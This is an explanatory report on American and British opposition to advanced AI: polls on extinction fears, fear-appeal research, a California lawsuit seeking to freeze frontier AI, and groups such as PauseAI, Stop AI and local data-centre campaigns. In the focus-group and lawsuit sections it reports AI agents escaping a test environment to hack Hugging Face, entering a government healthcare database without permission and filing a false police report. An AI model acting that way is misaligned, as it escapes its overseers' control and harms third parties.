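| April 2023 | Rethink Priorities | How likely is that within 10 years? | 9% at least moderately likely |
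| April 2023 | Rethink Priorities | What is the single most likely cause of extinction? | 4% chose AI |
| August 2025 | YouGov | What are the most likely causes? (up to three) | 16% chose AI |
| October 2025 | Yahoo/YouGov | How likely is AI to destroy humanity? | 53% very or somewhat likely |
| May–June 2026 | The Argument | Is humanity likely to go extinct because of AI? | 27% likely |
| September 2026 | Quinnipiac University | Are you concerned that future AI could threaten human survival? | 73% very or somewhat concerned |

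People give much lower figures when they are asked about a particular decade or asked to compare AI with other dangers. In August 2025, 55% picked nuclear war as a likely cause of extinction, more than three times as many as picked AI. The gap between 53% and 27% is harder to explain. "Destroy" could mean something short of extinction, and registered voters differ from all adults, but neither difference seems enough to halve the result. Many people probably have no settled opinion and form one when a pollster asks.

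Another YouGov survey, from early 2026, is consistent with this. In it, 41% of respondents were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race, which should include anyone who fears extinction from AI.

Polls that repeat the same wording are a better guide to change. Concern that AI will end the human race fell from 46% in April 2023 to 36% in a survey at the end of 2024, according to MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*. It has since risen, mostly among liberals. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* finds that concern rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026 among liberals, while among conservatives it went from 45% to 44%. This divide is a problem for activists who present extinction as a danger that unites everyone.

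Coxon's resignation may have raised the figures further, but there is no earlier result to compare with Quinnipiac's 73%. The share expecting AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives was 53%, barely changed since March. Even after the surge of attention, 52% were more worried about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about AI agents acting on their own.

Support for a pause depends at least as much on how the question is put. In 2023 about 60% backed one in YouGov's polls, but Rethink Priorities found 51% after telling people that some technology leaders disagreed. In the Bryson Gillette survey, just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until developers prove AI is safe. The Future of Life Institute campaigns for limits on AI, and people had read that critics warn of "extreme risks" before they answered. Two-thirds called possible extinction a good reason not to build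 superhuman AI, but 23% called it a bad reason, which suggests the answer scale confused some of them. Loss of control and the concentration of power scored almost exactly the same as extinction, so extinction did not stand out as a reason not to build it.

The AI Policy Institute, which also advocates regulation, asked 1,007 likely voters in June 2026 about a temporary ban on AI systems more powerful than today's. The ban was chosen by 63% when the only alternative was no regulation, but by 21% when the alternative was mandatory safety standards. When Quinnipiac offered four options in September, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone can evaluate its safety, and 47% preferred to slow down. Most Americans want more caution, but only a minority would choose what Yudkowsky and Soares are asking for if a milder policy were available.

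### Does fear make people act?

Psychologists have studied frightening messages for decades, mostly in health campaigns. The best-known account is the extended parallel process model, which the communication researcher Kim Witte proposed in 1992. In this model, people first judge whether a threat is serious and could affect them, and they ignore it if it doesn't seem to. Otherwise, they consider whether the recommended action would work and whether they could carry it out. If they believe both, they try to reduce the danger. If not, they try to reduce their fear instead, by avoiding the subject, deciding that the messenger is exaggerating, or giving up.

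The claim that fear with hope makes people do more has good support. In a 2015 review, Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues combined 127 papers on fear appeals, with more than 27,000 participants. Frightening messages changed attitudes, intentions and behaviour by a modest amount on average (about 0.29 of a standard deviation), and they worked better when they also told people that they could do something effective. The reviewers found no circumstances in which such messages backfired, so the popular claim that fear without hope makes people do less has weaker support.

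Their results also suggest that fear is better at prompting a single act than repeated ones. If the same is true of AI, a warning should bring in more signatures than long-term volunteers. The analogy is limited, though, because a vaccination protects the person who gets it even if nobody else does, while someone who protests against AI needs thousands of others to join and a government to respond. Climate change is a closer comparison. Saffron O'Neill and Sophie Nicholson-Cole reported in 2009, after studying British reactions to climate images, that frightening pictures caught people's attention but generally did little to make them feel personally engaged.

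There is little direct evidence on how warnings of extinction from AI affect activism. The petition experiment by Battiston and colleagues used statements about jobs and the economy. For an equivalent test of extinction warnings, researchers would give some people the warning alone and others the warning with a credible remedy, then count how many in each group came to a meeting.

The surveys fit Witte's model fairly well. Rethink Priorities found that people who thought extinction more likely were also more likely to support a pause, although this cannot show which belief came first. Everyday worry was linked more strongly to expecting net harm from AI than to expecting extinction, and 72% of Americans worried about AI only a little or not at all. By June 2026, a quarter of voters thought AI was likely to cause extinction but left it out of their top two issues. Jain thinks the danger remains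 theoretical for people until they see effects in their own lives.

Fatalism may be another reason. In the Bryson Gillette survey, 67% expected someone to develop superhuman AI and only 23% expected anything to prevent it. Among the people who knew most about what AI can already do, 79% thought possible extinction was a good reason not to build superhuman AI, compared with 48% of those who knew least. But the people who knew most were also the least hopeful, and only 15% of them expected anything to stop superhuman AI. On Witte's account, they are the people most likely to need persuading that protest could work.

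Gates argues in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers* (2026) that time is short and that grassroots groups have so little money that extra help would count for a lot. This answers people who doubt that one more volunteer would make a difference. The disarmament activists Benford studied relied on appeals to duty instead. Gates's article is one organiser's appeal for support and does not survey why people join.

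The warning of extinction attracted attention much more easily than it attracted volunteers. Grassroots groups were still short of money and people when Gates published the appeal on 25 November 2026, eleven weeks after Coxon's resignation.

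## Do everyday complaints and extinction warnings strengthen each other?

Groups that warn of extinction could look for volunteers among the millions of people who already object to data centres, layoffs and chatbots for children. Some campaigners are trying this. Other critics of AI think talk of extinction helps AI companies, and others doubt it matters much either way.

### Three views of extinction talk

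Many critics of the technology companies say that extinction talk distracts people from the harm AI is already doing. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* made this argument. Swoboda and colleagues summarise it as saying that doomsday stories spur countries to race for AI, which brings the companies investment and weakens calls for regulation. The stories also let a narrow group of executives dominate the debate. The philosopher David Thorstad adds that companies can use the subject to look responsible and politicians can use it to hide their failure to deal with present problems. Timnit Gebru regards extinction talk as a diversion by people who invest heavily in AI companies.

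There is some truth in this, since an executive who warns that his product could end the world is also telling investors that it is extremely powerful. But companies can find it just as convenient to talk about the present. Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global affairs, also wanted people to concentrate on current problems and was sceptical of futuristic predictions.

Other campaigners think the everyday complaints and the fear of extinction have the same cause. Irreplaceable, an American campaign group, says on its website that AI is taking jobs, making children less safe and raising electricity bills, and that executives "openly admit they're building a doomsday machine". It demands "a say", "a stake" and "a slowdown". The campaign group Ekō puts more weight on consent. It argues in *Stop the Race to Replace Humans* that billionaires are racing each other and using the world as a laboratory,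 with the public as test subjects. On this view, a data centre's neighbour and someone who fears extinction are both angry that a few companies are risking other people's lives without their consent. They could work together without agreeing on which risk is worse.

The behavioural scientist Caroline Orr Bueno thinks fear of extinction is a minor reason people oppose AI. In an April 2026 article on the news site Newswav, she accepts that some people fear Skynet, the murderous AI of the *Terminator* films, but says most are "way more concerned with their paycheck and the cost of utilities". If she is right, activists could stop mentioning extinction and lose few supporters.

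### Does fear of extinction crowd out other worries?

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the psychological part of the distraction argument. They registered their hypotheses in advance and ran three online experiments with a total of 10,800 people. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

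One group of participants read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity's survival. A second group read five about present harms, a third read five about benefits, and a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in topic but not in style. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments they also rated how likely the outcomes were within ten years and how much each would matter if it happened.

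People who read about extinction rated AI as more capable of causing it, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and 0.25 in June. They also rated AI as more capable of causing present harms, by 0.18 points in February and 0.12 in June, though the June difference could be chance after correcting for the number of hypotheses tested.

One result from May favours the distraction argument, but it disappeared when Hoes and Gilardi asked the same question of a larger sample in June. The May participants who had read about extinction thought present harms would matter less if they happened, by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale (adjusted p = 0.051). They did not think the harms any less likely.

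This is good evidence that people can worry more about extinction without worrying less about anything else. It is weaker evidence about the rest of the argument, because Thorstad and the *Nature* editors are mainly concerned with what companies and politicians do. A minister who spends a summit on superintelligence has less time for faulty benefits software, even if voters care about both. Reading five headlines once may also have less effect than years of news coverage.

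There is argument about companies and politicians, but little data. Swoboda and colleagues examined the claim that extinction talk attracts investment. Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the money and the fear. They found no evidence that the fear had brought in the money, though this doesn't rule it out. They also point out that extra investment could pay for work on present problems. One of them, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, so they are not neutral.

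### Does the extinction warning add anything?

Bueno is right that extinction is not most people's main worry about AI. Participants in Hoes and Gilardi's third experiment rated extinction as clearly less likely than present harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses, but about as serious if it happened.

It is less clear that pay and bills come first. For the website Clearer Thinking, Travis M., in *What’s scaring people about AI?*, asked 403 Americans in October 2025 to rate 16 concerns, one at a time and in random order, from 0 ("not at all concerned") to 4 ("extremely concerned"). These came top:

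| Rank | Concern |
|---|---|
| 1 | Misinformation, including deepfakes |
| 2 | Scams and the manipulation of individuals |
| 3 | Authoritarian control |
| 4 | Loss of jobs |
| 5 | Concentration of power |
| 6 | Autonomous weapons |
| 7 | Handing more and more control to AI |
| 8 | Ideological bias |

The scores below the top three were close together, so people may not worry more about jobs than about loss of control. When asked in general terms, 43% were more concerned about AI's effect on society than on their own lives, and only 2.4% said the reverse. This does not fit well with the idea that opponents are mostly thinking of their own pay. Still, the worry people rate highest may not be the one that leads them to attend a meeting.

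The best argument for combining the messages comes from Engagious, a research firm that tested them on voters of both parties. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women in July and August. In a dial test, people turn a dial as they listen to show their reactions. Engagious favours a message that starts with current problems (jobs, data centres, harm to children, dehumanisation and privacy), moves to emerging problems and then future catastrophe, and ends with proposed regulations.

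The July script supported its section on catastrophe with warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Liberals found these warnings fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. The August script replaced them with a real incident from July, in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Future dangers that had sounded like scaremongering now seemed plausible to them.

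Engagious does not give the number of participants or say who paid for the research. Focus groups are usually small, and a client who wants regulation would welcome the finding that "there is a compelling narrative" for it. The evidence for putting current problems first is also weaker than it looks, because the researchers expected in advance that this order would be best and report no test of another. In August they added the Hugging Face incident to the script, but they also admitted that the danger sounded like science fiction and dropped a claim that AI makes people dumber, so the incident may not be the only reason the message did better.

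Participants in the July groups supported all six proposed policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe, which also favours Bueno. The policies included government testing of AI systems, compulsory reporting of incidents, a "kill switch" and more local control over data centres. Extinction warnings seem to add little to the case for rules like these.

It matters more to people who want AI development to stop, because they need a danger large enough to justify a halt. A rise in electricity bills might justify a subsidy, but it would be a weak reason to halt research across a whole industry. None of these studies compared turnout after different messages, so it is unknown whether the combined message would also bring more people to a protest.

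### One lawsuit, two complaints

Benford and Snow call this combination frame bridging. Activists link two frames that are compatible but have had separate followings, usually so that each group can draw on the other's supporters. This works only if the frames share something, such as a culprit or a remedy.

A lawsuit in California shows how activists combine everyday complaints with extinction warnings. On 12 November 2026 four non-profits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). The plaintiffs are the consumer group Public Citizen, the child-safety group Heat Initiative, the Alliance for Secure AI and the Irreplaceable Education Fund.

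They chose an ordinary consumer-protection statute, California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful and unfair business practices. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the plaintiffs call unlawful:

- letting AI systems improve themselves repeatedly
- developing artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most mental tasks) or superintelligence
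- releasing advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks
- releasing systems that hack other people's computers
- releasing systems that can escape their developers' control

The plaintiffs also say the companies are creating a public nuisance, a legal term for harm to the public's health or its enjoyment of property.

Swenson reports in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) that the groups say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the dangers of AI. They probably say this because a private plaintiff can sue under the Unfair Competition Law only after losing money or property.

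Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) opens with events that it alleges have already happened, starting with the Hugging Face incident, which OpenAI took days to discover. It also alleges that AI agents got into an Australian government healthcare database without permission and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. These are familiar complaints about a faulty product, and a judge can consider them without having an opinion on superintelligence.

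The plaintiffs then quote warnings from the companies and their leaders, and comment that the companies are "not wrong". Altman said in 2015 that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world". Amodei put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%, and Musk warned of "civilization destruction". A Google DeepMind paper describes possible harms that "permanently destroy humanity".

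Critics such as Gebru see such warnings as self-promotion by the industry. The plaintiffs treat them as admissions, arguing that companies which know their product could kill everyone have no excuse for building it. This argument may work better in court than it did in the focus groups, where conservatives could dismiss the executives as unreliable. A company will find it awkward to tell a judge that its own chief executive was exaggerating.

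The plaintiffs need both the incidents and the warnings to justify the remedy they want. According to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026), they want an order that forbids the companies to develop or release anything more capable than their best systems on the day of filing. They also want to stop AI systems from conducting or directing research into more capable ones on their own. A few hacked databases would hardly justify such a drastic order. The warnings would justify it if a judge believed them, but without the incidents they would only be predictions. Even so, Public Citizen didn't lead with extinction when it announced the case. The headline of its *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026) mentions bioweapons and cyberattacks.

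The plaintiffs may well lose. Hetzscholdt (2026), in *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*, finds their evidence of danger much stronger than their case for the order. He thinks they treat developers' incomplete understanding of AI as a lack of control, although engineers manage risks in many systems they cannot fully predict. Lawyers already doubted in September that anyone could sue to prevent an AI catastrophe, according to Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?*. The day after the filing, no court had ruled and no defendant had filed a response.

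State officials have also linked present harms to concerns about future AI. Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI in June, alleging among other things that ChatGPT had harmed children. In September he asked the judge to stop the company developing new models without outside oversight. An OpenAI spokesman later said the company had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards. In October eight more states alleged that ChatGPT had coached users, including teenagers, to hurt themselves or others. They want financial penalties and a ban on OpenAI developing self-improving AI unless it can ensure that the models share human values. Suing over both children's safety and future AI does not seem to distract officials from either, though the demands about future AI could still take up more of a court's time.

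### Where the coalition strains

The lawsuit connects extinction with product safety, but none of the five practices concerns layoffs, electricity bills or the use of artists' work, which are much of what people are angry about. A broader coalition has to cover these too, and some campaigners are trying to build one. The signatories of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) include the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders, Progressive Democrats of America and PauseAI. Benford found that disarmament groups quarrelled more about ideological purity and territory when they took on wider issues.

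One likely quarrel is over how long AI development should stop. Irreplaceable asks for a "slowdown" on its home page, but it demands a freeze in its *National Walkout to Freeze AI*, called for 20 October. Its partners in the walkout included National Nurses United, the Women's March and Stop the AI Race. A slowdown, a pause until someone proves AI safe and a permanent ban on superintelligence are very different policies, and "Freeze AI Now" does not commit anyone to one of them. That vagueness will cause trouble if a company offers safety tests in exchange for permission to continue, because people who want a pause might accept the offer but people who want a ban could not.

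They also disagree about what a good outcome is. Irreplaceable wants AI that speeds up science and an economy in which everyone has a stake. Ekō says it understands why many people call themselves "anti-AI" but offers them a "better path" of trustworthy tools. An illustrator who wants image generators gone may not see either outcome as a victory.

Everyday complaints and extinction warnings also call for different timetables. In *Our Plan*, Irreplaceable spends 2026 building support and 2027 agreeing on demands with labour, consumer, child-safety and climate organisations. It expects binding federal rules by 1 January 2030. For a nurse worried about staffing, that is an ordinary political campaign. But the DeepMind paper in the lawsuit treats human-level AI as plausible by 2030, so anyone who takes its warning seriously has reason to think the plan is too slow.

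Left and right can agree on policies more easily than on the reasons for them. Travis M. found no significant link between people's politics and their overall concern about AI, although conservatives were slightly less worried about inequality and discrimination. In the Engagious groups, conservatives grudgingly accepted regulation but preferred specific measures to "more regulation", because they distrusted bureaucracy. They also worried more about China. Some conservative men feared that America would restrain itself while China did not, and most of those men supported a binding international agreement. Some liberals feared that companies would ignore the rules or that officials would enforce them badly. A campaign could address all these worries, but probably not in one speech. Irreplaceable may have trouble reaching conservatives because it collects donations through ActBlue, a platform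 for Democratic and progressive causes.

The hardest disagreement to settle is about what AI can do. Activists who warn of extinction think it is becoming too powerful to control, while some of the industry's sharpest critics think companies exaggerate its powers to sell it. Alex Hanna and Emily Bender called the warnings "end-of-humanity hype" in 2023. That year the *Washington Post* quoted critics who thought the warnings sounded "closer to a religion than research", according to *Big bang, low bar*, a paper on how people judge risks in public. The Hugging Face incident makes it harder to argue that AI agents can do no serious damage by themselves, but it does not show that they could kill everyone.

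People who think AI is overrated and people who fear it can oppose the same data centre, the first because it wastes electricity and the second because a company might use it to train something dangerous. A freeze on AI development is more likely to divide them. Someone who thinks AI is overrated may see little worth freezing, and may suspect that a lawsuit about unstoppable superintelligence helps the companies advertise their products.

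## Which groups organise the opposition, and how do they recruit?

Organisations that campaign against advanced AI are still small, and a march of about 300 people counted as a record in early 2026. Most of the best-known ones began by warning of human extinction. Campaigns against data centres have spread much further, and local residents started many of them.

PauseAI, Stop AI and ControlAI are the most prominent groups that warn of extinction. *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI*, a November 2025 article in the newsletter Transformer, compares all three. Transformer has a conflict of interest, because the Future of Life Institute funds both its publisher and PauseAI. *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026) explains how PauseAI and Stop AI fell out.

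| | PauseAI and PauseAI US | Stop AI | ControlAI | Local data-centre groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | Utrecht, May 2023 (PauseAI US is a separate organisation) | San Francisco Bay Area, 2024 | Offshoot of the AI start-up Conjecture, 2023 | Residents of places where companies want to build |
| Demand | A pause on the most powerful AI until developers can prove it safe | A permanent worldwide ban on superintelligence | A law making it a crime to create superintelligence | No data centre nearby, or a moratorium |
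| Size | National groups in several countries; PauseAI US active in 20 cities | About 20 members at a press conference in 2026 | A professional campaign, not a mass membership | 833 groups in 49 states by March 2026 |
| Tactics | Lawful protest and lobbying | Blockades, protests and interrupting events | Briefing lawmakers and advertising | Petitions, protests and local elections |
| Rules | No violence and no lawbreaking | No violence, but lawbreaking is acceptable | Holds no demonstrations | Each group sets its own |
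| A newcomer's first step | Filling in a form | Joining the online forum or a protest | Writing to a lawmaker | Joining neighbours who oppose a local plan |

### How PauseAI and ControlAI find supporters

Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch entrepreneur, put his job on hold to found PauseAI because he was worried about extinction. He began with a protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. A year later the group coordinated protests in thirteen countries, according to PauseAI's *About Us*. National groups have their own leaders and usually their own legal status. The international organisation gives them coaching and publicity material, and expects them to adapt its strategy to local conditions.

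The Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, is PauseAI's largest single funder. PauseAI also raises money from donations, other grants and merchandise, according to PauseAI's *Legal Information*, and its board members are unpaid. The British branch seems to have a small budget. A reader commenting on *One year of PauseAI UK*, the branch's review of its own work, put its minimum costs at £100,000 a year.

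PauseAI's *Growth Strategy* and its guide for volunteers describe how a newcomer becomes an active member:

1. The newcomer fills in a form, saying where they live and how they could help.
2. PauseAI invites them to its chat server, where most of the collaboration happens.
3. Someone from the onboarding team, itself made up of volunteers, gets in touch and offers a one-to-one call.
4. The caller asks them to help an existing local group, start a new one or join a team that works on a particular task.
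5. If they are willing to give time, they sign an agreement and formally become a volunteer.

The call is probably the most important step. People can easily ignore a newsletter, but someone who has just explained how she could help will find it harder to turn down a specific job. The call also helps solve Olson's problem, because she can see that her local group needs someone to run a stall and no longer has to wonder whether one more person would make a difference.

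PauseAI US asks its local group leaders to work 5 to 15 unpaid hours a week, according to its recruitment notice *Local Group Leader*. Leaders recruit others, lobby elected officials, collect signatures and get to know local journalists and activists. In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement*, an Australian maths teacher describes reading about AI risk on the forum LessWrong, discussing it privately, volunteering, and becoming a founding director of PauseAI Australia. The teacher started contacting politicians in early 2025, despite having "no connections", and found that speaking to them directly worked, though people for whom it didn't work are less likely to write about it.

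PauseAI also recruits at protests. Its *Theory of Change* recommends them partly because they bring in new members and make existing ones feel part of a community. It argues that even small protests can get good press coverage because the subject is new. That advantage will presumably fade as the subject becomes familiar.

The British branch does not try very hard to persuade the general public. It expects people to become worried mainly because of progress in AI, and then to find their way to the largest protest group. Other campaigners are spending money on persuasion. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported on an eight-week fellowship for online creators, including former climate activists and someone who used to make videos about books. Participants had to devote 60% of their output to AI's effects on society, such as job automation. Campaigners have also paid for social media posts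 and worked with well-known YouTubers. Viewers may therefore hear about the danger from a creator they already like, then look for a group to join.

PauseAI checks people more carefully as they become more involved. Elmore, who founded and runs PauseAI US, says the group vets volunteers and controls its messaging tightly. PauseAI requires protesters to agree to a code of conduct that rules out physical and verbal aggression, on the grounds that "violence is the quickest way to undermine our message and jeopardize our cause." But anyone can join its public chat server. The man later accused of attacking Sam Altman's home had joined it, though he had no role in the organisation.

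ControlAI needs fewer recruits because it focuses on people who already have power. It persuaded British MPs and members of the House of Lords to sign a statement on the risk of extinction. It also advertises, and in 2023 hired a blimp to fly over the first AI Safety Summit. Connor Leahy, its American director, argued in Democracy Now!'s *AI Superintelligence Is Not a Tool, It's an Adversary Threatening Humanity* that the main obstacle is ignorance. He said that most people he meets in Congress have not heard about the danger, and that many are worried once they have. He asked viewers to contact their lawmakers, which takes a few minutes and no training.

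PauseAI also lobbies, and its British branch got 63 politicians to sign an open letter. The groups differ more on whether they also want to draw large crowds. According to Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, people concerned about AI safety have mostly worked behind the scenes. Some activists now want to copy the climate movement's broad public campaigns, but others think that would be a mistake.

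### Stop AI's blockades and hunger strike

Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter were involved in PauseAI before they founded Stop AI. They wanted to break the law nonviolently, which PauseAI would not allow, and Elmore told Goldman that she "kicked them out."

Stop AI asked much more of its members. Kirchner moved from Seattle to the Bay Area to start it, and Reichstadter left two teenage children in Miami to join the campaign. KQED's *OpenAI Critic Arrested for SF Protest Ahead of Activist Group's Criminal Trial* reports that most of the group once lived together in a house in West Oakland. Wynd Kaufmyn, who had taught at City College of San Francisco for some 40 years, became alarmed after going to presentations about AI. She came to believe there was "a credible risk of human extinction within the next one to three years", a belief that may make a night in a police cell seem minor.

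Stop AI was also rude to potential allies. In February 2025 one of its protesters got on stage at an effective altruism conference and called a speaker a murderer because he chaired a trust that helps oversee Anthropic. In April another shouted during an event with Yoshua Bengio, one of the best-known scientists to warn about AI. These disruptions probably lost the group some support among AI safety researchers, but they may have appealed to people who distrust those researchers. Emile Torres, one of the group's most prominent supporters, is a fierce critic of effective altruism.

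Stop AI's members blocked OpenAI's doors several times between October 2024 and February 2025. Kaufmyn was later jailed over a blockade that took place on a Saturday, when the offices were closed, so it is unlikely to have slowed any research. According to the San Francisco District Attorney, police told the protesters they could carry on if they moved a few feet to the public pavement, but they refused.

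The defendants treated arrest and trial as part of the campaign, readily admitting what they had done and going to court to publicise their cause. In November 2025 a member of their defence team got on stage during a public event and served Altman with a subpoena to testify. This made national news, but a court threw out the subpoena the following month. Kaufmyn's lawyer planned to use the necessity defence, which excuses a crime committed to prevent a greater harm.

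The trial itself was harder to publicise. Only one news outlet came to the press conference that Kaufmyn and about 20 other members held before her first day in court, according to Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* (2026). Her two-week sentence attracted more attention. Speaking from jail, Kaufmyn warned that AI might kill everyone and also blamed it for surveillance, lost jobs and suicides, addressing an audience that might have accepted only one of these two kinds of argument.

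In September 2025 three other activists, including Reichstadter, went on hunger strike outside the offices of AI companies. Reichstadter chose Anthropic and wanted Dario Amodei to meet him, acknowledge the danger to humanity and call for an end to the technology's development. He stopped after 30 days without a reply because, he said, his body was beginning to shut down.

A hunger strike puts moral pressure on its target, and it works best when the target would be embarrassed to let the striker suffer. Amodei evidently thought he could ignore this one. The strike still brought Stop AI some attention, although it is not entirely clear whether Reichstadter was acting for the group. Stop AI says it removed him in 2025, but Gazetteer SF described him as affiliated with the group in 2026, when he spoke at the press conference.

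### The break with Sam Kirchner

On 21 November 2025 OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices. People who called the police that day said Kirchner, then 27, had threatened to go to several of the company's offices and murder people. He had missed a court hearing over the blockades, and a judge issued a warrant for his arrest.

Stop AI accused Kirchner of assaulting a member who had refused him access to the group's money. In a statement reproduced in *OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices*, the group said that he had renounced nonviolence and that the member feared Kirchner might get a weapon and use it against AI company employees. Stop AI says it kept him from the money, warned the police and expelled him. Kirchner wrote online that he was no longer associated with the group.

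The man who says Kirchner hit him told *The Atlantic* that Kirchner had said the "nonviolence ship has sailed for me", a remark that Futurism later repeated. Members of Stop AI also told the magazine that they did not think Kirchner was a danger to the public and were more worried about his health. Nobody in the group had seen him again by the time of Kaufmyn's trial, when she turned to the camera at a press conference and asked him to get in touch.

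The allegations are unproven, but if the group's account is accurate, its members applied the rule against violence to one of its founders and reported him to the authorities within days. Stop AI now has five joint leaders. One of them, Valerie Sizemore, told Goldman that nonviolent organising matters even more after such events because it can "give people something other than violence to do".

### The protests of 2026

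In February 2026 about 300 people marched past the offices of OpenAI and other technology companies in London. PauseAI UK calls it the largest protest ever held solely about the risks of AI. PauseAI UK organised the march with several other groups, including Pull the Plug, a new group concerned with the harm AI already does. Equal numbers came from each of these two groups, so PauseAI's supporters made up at most half the crowd. A joint march is an easy way for the two sides to cooperate, because they don't have to agree on a policy.

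American protests were similar in size. On 21 March people gathered outside OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco to call for a pause. Stop AI joined a "Stop the AI Race" protest in the city that month, so its members were again campaigning lawfully alongside others. The novelist Robin Sloan (2026) joined a march there in July and put the crowd in the "low hundreds". He found it "goofy and polite", with a marching band and a banner saying that powerful AI was not inevitable.

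In September, the month Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, there were protests in San Francisco, in Poland, and at OpenAI's office in Bellevue, near Seattle. Eastman (2026), in *Manufactured AI Panic Hits the Streets, Complete With T-Shirts, Marching Robots*, mocks them as artificial. Printed T-shirts suggest that someone planned a protest, but they aren't evidence that the people wearing them are insincere. McCarthy and Zald would expect any sizeable protest to need money and planning.

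Some campaigners now hope for a much bigger movement. In *Freeze AI!*, Lovely (2026) proposes learning from the nuclear freeze movement of the early 1980s, which wanted the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Hundreds of thousands of people rallied in New York in June 1982, near the campaign's height. In *Why AI Doomers Look to the Nuclear Freeze Movement*, Rothman (2026) thinks the freeze is a poor model and quotes the columnist Charles Krauthammer, who called it "an idea of unmatched strategic vacuity".

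Even if a freeze is bad policy, it can be a good slogan for organising because it is short and people can support it without understanding the technology. Campaigners against nuclear weapons also had churches, town meetings and peace groups to organise through. AI campaigners have fewer such networks, which is one reason they might want to work with people who oppose data centres.

### How neighbours organise against data centres

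The most widely quoted figures on this opposition come from Data Center Watch, a project of 10a Labs, a company that does AI research and tests AI systems by attacking them. Its first report, in spring 2025, found at least 142 activist groups in 24 states. Fortune (2026) reported that there were 396 by the end of that year and 833 by the end of March 2026. Data Center Watch (2026) found groups in 49 states.

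The project also tracks developments that local opposition has blocked or delayed. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) counts at least 75 between January and March, worth about $130 billion. The total value for all of 2025 was $156 billion, according to The Online Citizen's *Data center opposition blocks US$130 billion in projects in record first quarter* (2026).

These figures may overstate the opposition's success, because a company can still build a delayed project. In the two years covered by Data Center Watch's *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*, delayed projects made up $46 billion of the total and blocked projects only $18 billion. It can also be hard to tell whether neighbours or something else, such as a shortage of electricity, held up a project. And researchers who search harder for activist groups will find more of them. Even so, the figures would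 have to be very wrong for the opposition to be declining.

Many of the organisers are new to politics. The Miami Herald describes Bart and Amy Snyder, farmers in Wolcott, Indiana, who learned that a company planned a data centre 300 yards from their home. Worried about their groundwater, they set out to unseat three county officials who had backed the plan. In Boise, Idaho, the musician Jack Gardner discovered that AI had made songs with copyrighted music. He and his wife, a band teacher, founded a local group to call for new laws.

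A plan to build a data centre is often enough to make neighbours join the opposition, and they don't have to agree on anything else. *The People vs. AI* (Chow and Booth, 2026) describes a gathering of nearly 200 activists in Virginia that included both Republicans and Democrats.

Campaigns also spread from one town to the next. The Soufan Center's *Violent Threats and Data Center Resistance Accelerate* (2026) found that people who live near working data centres post about noise, bills and polluted water, and that readers elsewhere then organise before anyone builds one near them. Some of these posts may be exaggerated or unrepresentative, but they are persuasive partly because they come from ordinary residents rather than a campaign group.

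State legislators have noticed the opposition, and they filed more than 300 bills on data centres in the first six weeks of 2026. Those in 14 states proposed a statewide moratorium, a temporary halt to building. Maine came within one House vote of passing the first. The Soufan Center's *A Year of Monitoring* (2026) reports that New York had passed it by July, for very large ("hyperscale") centres. Supporters presented the moratorium as a way to keep electricity bills down and protect the environment. In Monterey Park, California, residents voted to ban data centres from the city permanently.

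PauseAI has campaigned since 2023 but has won nothing comparable, mostly because it asks for much more. A county can refuse a building permit on its own authority, while a pause would probably require several countries to act. Even so, a company refused a permit may build in the next county.

### Do radical groups help moderate ones?

Sociologists call the more confrontational part of a movement its radical flank. It might help moderates by making them look reasonable, or hurt them by making the whole movement look dangerous. PauseAI's leaders clearly fear that it will hurt them. PauseAI US said after the lockdown that it had not worked with Stop AI since the group was founded.

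Experiments give some support to the more hopeful view. Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg tested it in 2022 in two online studies with 2,772 participants, one about animal rights and the other about climate change. Participants supported a moderate group more when they had also read about a radical group in the same movement. Radical tactics, such as destroying property, produced this effect, but radical aims did not. The moderate group seemed less extreme by comparison, so participants identified with it more.

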